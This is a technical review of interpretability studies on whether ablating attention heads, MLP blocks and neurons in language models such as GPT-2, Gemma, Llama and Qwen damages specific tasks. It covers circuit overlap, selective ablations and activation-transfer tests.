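### Why whole-component circuits overlap so much

The overlap between two circuits is commonly measured with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For whole-component circuits found with EAP-IG, the index averaged 0.56 between different tasks. In the Gemma models, the true-or-false logic and indirect-object tasks had identical circuits.

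The size of these circuits helps explain this. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, it contains all 28 MLP blocks and 29 attention heads. Few abilities are likely to survive ablating so much of a model, so a floor effect could explain much of the near-zero gap. Circuits this large also make a matched control impossible. Only two MLP blocks lie outside Gemma's addition circuit, so no random set drawn from outside it can match its 24.

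The near-zero gap therefore shows that these large circuits are not specific, but it is weak evidence about smaller sets of components. When Li and Subramani limited circuits to the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When circuits included the top 5% or more, ablating most of them harmed performance on other tasks about as much as ablating those tasks' own circuits did.

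They also tested whether the components unique to one task's circuit were specific to that task. For this test, they used stricter circuits, made only of components that reached the top 10% on every prompt. They divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components unique to each circuit, then ablated these parts separately.

Ablating the shared core did the most damage on five of the six tasks. For those five, ablating the components unique to a task's circuit harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Some of these components may have just missed the cut-off for the other tasks' circuits, or an error in estimating their importance may have put them on the list.

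Addition was the exception, as ablating the components unique to its circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. This shows that the procedure can find specificity even among whole heads and blocks. However, addition is the only one of the six tasks with a numerical answer, so these components might be specific to working with numbers in general. Testing a second numerical task, such as subtraction, would help settle this.

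### Neurons are more specific but less consistent

Neuron circuits show a much clearer difference between ablating a task's own components and ablating another task's. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the addition circuit removed all accuracy on addition. For the three multiple-choice tasks, ablating the task's own circuit removed 55% to 72% of its accuracy. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26% to 31% of accuracy on these four tasks on average.

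Ablating a neuron circuit also removes much less of the model. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 2,200 neurons, or 1% of the total. Some of these circuits' greater specificity may come from their smaller size rather than from the finer division of the model. The average gap falls as the circuits grow, from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG when the researchers keep the top 30% of neurons for each prompt. But size is not the whole explanation, because ablating these circuits harmed their own tasks, compared with controls, almost as much as ablating the whole-component circuits did.

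The overlap between neuron circuits is close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks, but this is weaker evidence than the ablations. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard science questions has 173 neurons and the one for colour questions has 6,874. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.025 (173/6,874).

The specificity gap has a similar weakness because it averages over the other tasks. The neuron circuits for the easy and hard science questions overlap substantially, so ablating either probably harms both tasks. Either gap can still be large because the average also includes four less related circuits. A harder test would compare ablating a task's own circuit with ablating whichever other circuit harms that task most.

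The main weakness of neuron circuits is that they omit nearly all of the most important neurons on a typical prompt. Li and Subramani measured the share of each prompt's most important components that also belonged to the task's circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the median was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. For neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%.

In the indirect-object task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 learned features that were important for at least half of the sentences also left accuracy unchanged, at 100%. But removing the most important features for each individual sentence lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence. Looking only for components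 that matter across the whole task would therefore miss the ones that determine the answer.

### Different search methods find different circuits

In this experiment, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, whole-component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, and neuron circuits had an average of 0.16. The whole-component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks were more similar, with an index of 0.56.

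This makes any single overlap figure hard to interpret, including the 78% in GPT-2 Medium, which comes from a third method and counts only heads. The contrast between neurons and whole components is better supported because it appeared under both methods. Cross-task ablations are also easier to interpret than lists of components, because even if a method chooses a strange set, ablating it shows directly which tasks the model performs worse without it.

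### Two kinds of aphasia, overlapping lesions

Researchers can also compare the components behind two kinds of failure. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) does this in 11 models, including GPT-2 XL, using two types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little.

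The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers who had done the same tasks, and on examples of garbled model output. To produce a given type of aphasia, they ranked heads by how much zeroing each one made the model's answer resemble that type. They then zeroed more and more heads until the classifier gave the type a probability above 50%, and restored any heads that weren't needed.

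In the 13 cases where the search produced both deficits in the same model on the same task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads. This was three times the overlap expected by chance, and it was statistically significant in 11 cases. If separate parts of the models prevented the two deficits, the lesions should have had few heads in common. The more zeroing a single head made an answer resemble Broca's aphasia, the more it usually made the answer resemble Wernicke's, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

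The measure could produce some of this similarity. When an answer becomes less like healthy speech, the classifier assigns more probability to the other categories, so its scores for both deficits can rise together. It also identified only 42 of 92 held-out transcripts of Wernicke's aphasia. The shared heads may therefore be ones whose ablation damages speech in general.

Tests on other material support that interpretation. The table shows GPT-2 XL's results after the three lesions that produced one of these two types. The short questions tested comprehension and repetition, and a language model counted signs of aphasia in longer answers to new prompts.

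| Lesion, and the task used to find it | Heads zeroed, of 1,200 | Short questions right, of 15 | Signs of aphasia per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Broca's, sandwich | 146 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Wernicke's, sandwich | 188 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Wernicke's, Cinderella | 244 | 4 | 4.4 |

Across all the models, the lesions usually made language worse on new prompts but rarely produced the intended type of aphasia. The classifier found it in only 1 of 184 answers after Broca's and Wernicke's lesions. The search had found heads whose removal produced a certain kind of answer to one prompt, which is a much narrower result than finding the heads that prevent a certain kind of aphasia.

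### Reuse may be how models generalise

Li and Subramani point out that treating a lack of specificity as a disappointment assumes that different tasks should have different circuits. Training may instead favour operations that work in many settings, and models may handle unfamiliar prompts because they can apply the same operations to them.

Other work gives this idea some support. Li and Subramani report that Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar text-editing operations in language models, and that combining these circuits could represent more complex operations. The results from GPT-2 Medium also fit, since the same heads seem to help select both names and colours.

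If this view is right, asking which operation a component performs is often more useful than asking which task it serves. A cross-task table would show that L10H7, the copy-suppressing head, is not specific to names, but discovering what it does would require studying the head itself.

Reuse across tasks makes a non-specific component more interesting, but it does not make the component specific to one task. A claim of reuse also needs its own evidence, because circuits can overlap for other reasons. Addition and science questions have no obvious algorithm in common, so the overlap between their circuits more likely reflects general-purpose components or the size of the circuits. The claim is more convincing when the shared components matter for several tasks that need the same operation and matter much less for tasks that don't.

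### What the newer results imply for GPT-2

A matched random control cannot establish specificity in any model, including GPT-2, but the gaps may not be the same size in GPT-2 as in the newer models. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10% would be about 16 components. If the search favoured MLP blocks as strongly as it did in the newer models, it could select most of GPT-2 small's 12 MLP blocks, including MLP 0, whose removal disrupts many tasks. Circuits made only of heads could be more distinct, as the lack of overlap between the indirect-object and later-year circuits suggests. Zero and mean ablation are also less likely to agree closely in GPT-2, where average outputs are often far from zero.

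GPT-2 small also fails at some of the six tasks, including addition, so a fair cross-task table would need tasks it can do. Identifying indirect objects, predicting later years, continuing month sequences and copying would be a reasonable start. Ablating heads and MLP blocks separately would then show whether any lack of specificity comes from a few shared MLP blocks or extends to the heads.

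## Selective damage in GPT-2 XL and newer models, and the transfer test

Many of Li and Subramani's circuits were so large that ablating one damaged performance on nearly every task. Ablating a smaller set of heads can do much more selective damage. In the clearest case in the GPT-2 family, removing 38 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads left it unable to name any of the capital cities in a test, while its score on an unrelated task did not fall.

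### Reading a relation from a head's weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, chose these heads without using ablation. They calculated what each head would write if it attended to a given word. Let e be the vector for token s, W the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it adds to the residual stream, and U the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Then

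m(s) = e W U

is a list of 50,257 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each number shows how much the head would raise or lower that token's logit. For GPT-2, Elhelo and Geva first passed e through MLP 0, which makes sense because later layers rely on that block's encoding of each word.

They represented a relation as a list of word pairs, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo. A head's score for the relation is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the ten tokens that the head raises most:

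score = (pairs with t in the top ten of m(s)) / (all pairs)

A head that raised the right capital for 20 of 40 countries would score 0.5. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. That threshold is well above chance, because ten tokens picked at random from 50,257 would almost never include the right one. In GPT-2 XL, 250 heads reached the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. Sixty heads reached it for capitals, and the best scored 0.98.

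This calculation ignores where a head attends, so a head could score well on capitals without attending to a country. Elhelo and Geva therefore ran the model on sentences such as "This is a document about England" and recorded each head's output at the last word. The capital scores correlated with the heads' behaviour at 0.98 when each head could attend only to that word, and at 0.88 when it could attend to the whole sentence.

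### Removing the capital-city heads

Elhelo and Geva then zeroed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, adding one head at a time. They stopped when accuracy reached zero, when no heads with a score above zero remained, or when they had zeroed 150 heads. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and they also tested the model on control tasks with other relations. The table shows six of the ten relations they tested in GPT-2 XL.

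| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy on the relation | Accuracy with random heads removed | Control tasks | Accuracy on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 38 | 88% → 0% | 86% | 1 | 71% → 72% |
| Product to company | 73 | 40% → 8% | 40% | 1 | 40% → 41% |
| Noun to pronoun | 27 | 71% → 53% | 69% | 4 | 72% → 69% |
| Copying a name | 133 | 76% → 0% | 65% | 1 | 71% → 60% |
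| Year to next year | 54 | 53% → 0% | 50% | 1 | 71% → 45% |
| Object to category | 99 | 71% → 32% | 70% | 1 | 71% → 41% |

The capitals result is about as selective as an ablation can be. The control task did not get worse at all, so no change of scale could make it look more damaged than the capitals task.

The last row is less convincing evidence of selective damage. Removing the object-to-category heads, which supply answers such as "animal" for "tiger", cut accuracy on that relation by 39 percentage points, but it also cut accuracy on the control task by 30 points (a fall of 42%). Both tasks started at 71%, so differences in difficulty are not an obvious explanation. The heads matter slightly more for categories, but most of the damage is common to both tasks. The random control alone would make this row look almost as good as the one for capitals, because removing 99 random heads hardly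 changed accuracy on the relation.

Several relations had too few control tasks for a firm conclusion. Six of the ten had only one, and three (copying, country to language, and verb to past tense) had none. Elhelo and Geva accepted a control task only if its baseline accuracy was within 20 points of the target's and fewer than 15% of the target's heads also implemented the control relation. The accuracy rule makes the comparison fairer, but the overlap rule excludes the tasks that ablation is most likely to damage, which makes the heads look more specific. Naming a country's official language was a natural control for the capital heads, and GPT-2 XL's accuracy on it (96%) was close enough, so the overlap rule probably excluded it. The 38 capital heads could therefore be specific to facts about countries, not to capitals.

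Elhelo and Geva zeroed each head only at the last token of the prompt, which also limited the general damage. In "The capital of France is", the heads still worked normally at "France". The experiment measures what the heads contribute where the model produces its answer, and gives little evidence about what else they do earlier in the text.

Experiments on newer models give similar results for capitals, with more controls. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 19 heads lowered accuracy from 89% to 22%, while average accuracy on five control tasks stayed at 87%. However, a head that implements one relation may also implement others. Of the heads that Elhelo and Geva classified in GPT-2 XL, 38% implemented relations from more than one of their broad categories, such as knowledge and grammar.

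### Searching for five important heads

Elhelo and Geva's method works only for operations that link one word to another. For broader skills, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a search based on ablation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so choosing the most damaging head, removing it and repeating this four times would take about 5,120 evaluations. The researchers instead removed a different random set of heads in each of 100 to 200 runs, then fitted the equation

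accuracy in a run = b + sum of x_j over the heads removed + error

Here b is the intact model's accuracy and x_j is the estimated effect of removing head j. There are far more heads than runs, so the researchers used lasso regression, which sets most of the estimates to zero. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, so it can miss heads that other heads can replace.

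The researchers tested six Llama and Qwen models on mathematical word problems, programming, swearing and rhyming. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the researchers removed the five selected heads. The general score is the average across four benchmarks of reading, reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Maths | General score (maths heads removed) | Programming | General score (programming heads removed) |
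|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 2.2 |

Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths score by about 6 points, so the selected heads clearly matter more than most. Removing the heads found with word problems also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points, and removing those found with arithmetic lowered accuracy on word problems by 37 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the heads found with word problems lowered accuracy on those problems from 32.9% to 10.1% but on arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so "maths heads" would be too broad a name for them.

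Removing a single head sometimes caused most of the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only the top-ranked maths head, apparently L15H13, lowered accuracy on word problems from 78.5% to 50.4% and left the general score unchanged. Earlier work had found that L15H13 attends to the second number in a sum and L16H21 to the first. The agreement with earlier work is reassuring because the search gives unstable lists. With 100 runs, it recovered on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when the researchers ablated every head separately.

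### What the general score can hide

The selected sets look specific partly because the researchers excluded "universal" heads from them. The search sometimes returned these heads, and ablating them damaged many abilities. Ablating one of them, L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the average score by 81 points on maths, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model then answered every problem in one programming test with the same prime-checking function. Excluding such heads is sensible when looking for specialised ones, but the remaining five may not be the heads that matter most for the skill.

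Removing the programming heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its average score on four general benchmarks by only 3.7 points, but accuracy on one of them, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage, fell from 80.4% to 71.3%.

The general benchmarks also differ from the target tasks in format, because they let the model choose from given answers, while the word problems and programming tasks require it to write a solution. Wang and Bagci noted that multiple-choice tests can make damaged models look robust, so a small loss on them does not rule out general disruption. However, the results for the random heads and the effect on arithmetic make a purely general explanation less likely. Testing each skill's heads on the other three skills would be a stronger control than adding another multiple-choice exam.

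The swearing test shows how a difference in format can mislead. Its 12 prompts ask for swear words, for example so that a parent can tell a son not to use them. Removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of swear words by 82% and the general score by 0.2 points. The head may help produce those words, but it might instead affect whether the model agrees to answer or replaces letters with asterisks, which a reading test could not reveal. Prompts that ask for other sensitive lists would help distinguish these explanations.

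In Llama-3.2-3B, the head L0H14 looked specific to a subject but was tied to a format. Removing it lowered accuracy by 41 points on hazardous biology questions and by only 1.3 on mathematical word problems, which on their own would suggest a biology head. But its removal also lowered accuracy by 37 points on the broad MMLU exam, 20 on chemistry questions and 15 on cybersecurity questions. The four tests with large drops all use multiple-choice questions about knowledge. A useful control for a biology head would therefore be a multiple-choice test on another subject.

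### Weaker effects in two Pythia models

Removing a few heads does not always have such large effects, even when those heads attend to the right words. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how two Pythia models tell apart different meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's representations of the word in two such phrases predicted human ratings of how closely the meanings are related. In the intact models, this distance explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

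The researchers looked for heads that attended from "lamb" to the word before it, and did so more strongly as the model's performance improved during training. They zeroed the weights that determine where a head attends, rather than removing its output. As controls, they used heads that lacked this pattern but were in the same layers.

In Pythia-14M, disabling the attention of one or both of two such heads lowered the share of variation explained by about 3 percentage points more than disabling that of control heads. In Pythia-410M, the extra loss was only about 0.1 points when averaged across layers, and it disappeared in the best-performing layer. Judged by their attention, the heads in the larger model were the better candidates, because several still attended to the informative word when Rivière and Trott moved it or changed its part of speech. One of the two heads in the smaller model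 mostly attended to the preceding word, so in "friendly sort of lamb" it attended to "of".

The larger model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller one, so other heads may provide the same information as the disabled ones. Rivière and Trott also didn't test an off-target task, and they leave open whether the heads are specific to ambiguous words. Testing "marinated pork" would help answer this, because "pork" needs no disambiguation but still follows an adjective. If disabling the heads changed the model's representation of "pork" just as much, the heads would probably serve adjectives and nouns in general.

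### Separating examples from instructions

Differences in format and subject cause fewer problems when two tasks require the same answers. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's plural or its opposite, with two kinds of prompt for each task. One kind gave ten examples from which the model had to infer the task, and the other gave an instruction and one example.

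The researchers multiplied each head's output by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted the gates on five tasks so that the model did well with one kind of prompt and badly with the other, then tested those gates on the sixth task. The table shows accuracy when the sixth task was forming plurals.

| Gates | Ten examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Fitted to suppress instructions | 92% | 0% |
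| Fitted to suppress examples | 0% | 21% |

This is a strict double dissociation, because under each set of gates, accuracy was lower on the kind of prompt that set was meant to suppress. But the set fitted to suppress examples also lowered accuracy on instructions by 77 points, so the separation is far from complete. Of the six tasks, performance with examples held up in four when the gates suppressed instructions, and performance with instructions held up in three when the gates suppressed examples.

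The result also comes from gating all the heads together, not any one head. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates to make correct answers unlikely for one kind of prompt, so the gates may steer the model towards wrong answers as well as removing something it needs.

In the same study, different combinations of heads could evidently support the same task, which makes it harder to assign a fixed role to a head. The researchers fitted a simpler version of the gates ten times, aiming only for performance on a task. On grammar tasks, about 70% of heads helped in at least one fit, but only about 1% helped in every fit. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% helped in every fit, depending on the model.

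### A selectivity screen on three models

An ablation that does selective damage may still reveal little about what the heads do. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a test of this, in which selective ablations were followed by more demanding experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Quirke wrote 25 prompts in each of six families: sums, comparisons of numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, clock times and facts.

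Quirke zeroed each head at every token and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A head's selectivity was its effect on the target family minus its largest effect on any other family. Quirke then chose the five most selective heads for each of the 18 pairs of model and family and removed them together.

Quirke classed 13 of the 18 sets as cleanly selective, two as selective with broader damage, and three as not selective. The table gives examples, with effects in nats.

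| Model and family | Effect on target | Largest effect elsewhere | Second as a share of first | Quirke's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, number properties | 0.545 | 0.014 | 3% | Clean |
| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 26% | Clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 60% | Clean |
| Mistral, number properties | 0.543 | 0.240 | 44% | Broad |
| Mistral, sums | 0.951 | 0.953 | 100% | Not selective |

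These labels are only a rough guide, so the effects are more informative than the count of 13. Llama's dates set counts as clean even though the damage to another family was 60% as large, while Mistral's number-properties set counts as broad with a figure of 44%.

The choice of measure also matters. In Qwen, removing L23H12, the most selective head for sums, affected log-probabilities more for sums than for other prompts. But when Quirke let the model write its answers, removing the head turned 9.2% of 120 sums from right to wrong and did the same to 10.0% of prompts in another family.

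### Restoring the activation

Quirke examined Qwen's clock-time heads in more detail, using prompts that asked what time it would be some number of hours before or after a given time. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest effect on another family was 0.486 nats, which divides the probability by about 1.6.

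To find out at which tokens the heads' output mattered, Quirke removed it at every token and then restored the original values at some of them. The table shows how much of the damage each restoration repaired.

| Heads removed from Qwen | Repaired by restoring prompt tokens | Repaired by restoring answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L0H0, the top head for clock times | 82% | 6% |
| All five heads for clock times | 72% | 48% |
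| L23H12, the top head for sums | 2% | 100% |

L0H0 therefore matters while Qwen processes the question, and L23H12 matters while it produces the answer. Information about the requested operation might be easier to find in a head like L0H0. But restoration shows only where a head's output was needed in that prompt, so a head that helped Qwen recognise digits could give the same result as one that signalled addition.

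Reading information about a task from a head's output doesn't show that the head is specific to that task either. Quirke trained simple classifiers to identify the prompt family from the selected heads' output, and the classifiers were right 76% to 93% of the time. But overall, random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Information about the task was available in many heads, whether or not the model used it there.

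### Moving the activation to another prompt

Quirke's hardest test was to move a head's output from one prompt, the source, into another, the target. Suppose the source is "What time is it three hours after 5:00?" and the target is "What time is it three hours before 5:00?" The correct answer to the target is 2:00. If the head carries an instruction to add, inserting its output from the source into the target should make 8:00 more likely, and ideally the model's top choice.

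Moving L0H0's output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. Quirke also ran a same-computation control, in which the source and target required the same operation but differed in other ways. Moving L0H0's output then raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.338 nats, so the first increase is not good evidence that the head carries the operation. Using all five heads gave the same pattern, with increases of 1.328 nats for a change of operation and 1.600 for the control.

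Quirke also found that other candidate answers, including impossible times, became more likely, and concluded that the transfer carried general context from the source prompt. It evidently did not carry the difference between adding and subtracting. L0H0's position in layer 0 may help explain this. A head there works directly on the encoded words, so replacing its output throughout a prompt could give later layers misleading information about what the prompt contained. Swapping the output of GPT-2 small's MLP 0 between prompts can cause a similar problem.

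Quirke used several controls because a transfer can change an answer for different reasons.

| Control | How it works | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | The operation stays the same, but other features of the prompt change | The transfer carries context, not the operation |
| Same answer | The operation changes, but the answer stays the same | The transfer carries the answer or general context |
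| Same prompt | The prompt receives its own original output | The procedure itself disturbs the model |

The same-answer control matters because 9 can be the answer to an addition or a multiplication problem. If a transfer makes 9 more likely, the head may be carrying the number rather than the operation that produced it.

None of the heads in Quirke's main comparison passed the transfer test. In Llama, moving the output of a head for comparing numbers lowered the source answer's log-probability by 0.21 nats. Moving the output of a head for dates in Mistral changed it by only 0.001 nats. Mistral's heads for comparing numbers had larger effects, but so did the controls.

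### Could the transfer test have succeeded?

A negative result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect, so Quirke tried to transfer information that was known to be present. In Qwen, a direction in the residual stream can represent a task that the model has inferred from examples. Adding that direction to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. This second case is much closer to the transfer between clock-time prompts, where the target prompt already states which operation to use.

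Quirke also trained three small networks to add and subtract, each with a different random seed. One of them stored the chosen operation in a compact form. In that network, the intervention raised the share of answers that matched the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. This shows that an explicit instruction can be overridden, but the evidence comes from one tiny network, and the intervention changed the residual stream instead of a head's output. No experiment showed that the test could detect an operation carried by attention heads in the larger models.

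Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about eight of the 15 model-family pairs (not counting facts), though these included all three models and all five families. The transfers also tested only selected heads, so MLP blocks or a larger group of heads could determine which operation the model performs.

### Why a failed transfer does not refute selective damage

Removing the five heads did 1.389 nats more damage on clock times than on any other family tested, and the failed transfer in Qwen does not change that result. The failure does count against the stronger claim that L0H0 carries a reusable instruction to add or subtract times.

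The two experiments also compared different things. The ablation compared clock times with other families, such as sums and dates, while the transfer compared addition with subtraction within clock times. Ablating a head that helped Qwen read any clock time would do selective damage, but moving that head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt would not change the operation, because Qwen has to read the times the same way in both. To test whether a head carries something particular to clock times, a researcher could move its output between clock-time prompts and ordinary sums with matching numbers.

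A successful transfer also would not show that a head is specific to one task. A head that could impose the instruction "subtract" on any prompt would have a clear function, but ablating it might damage performance on sums, dates and clock times equally.
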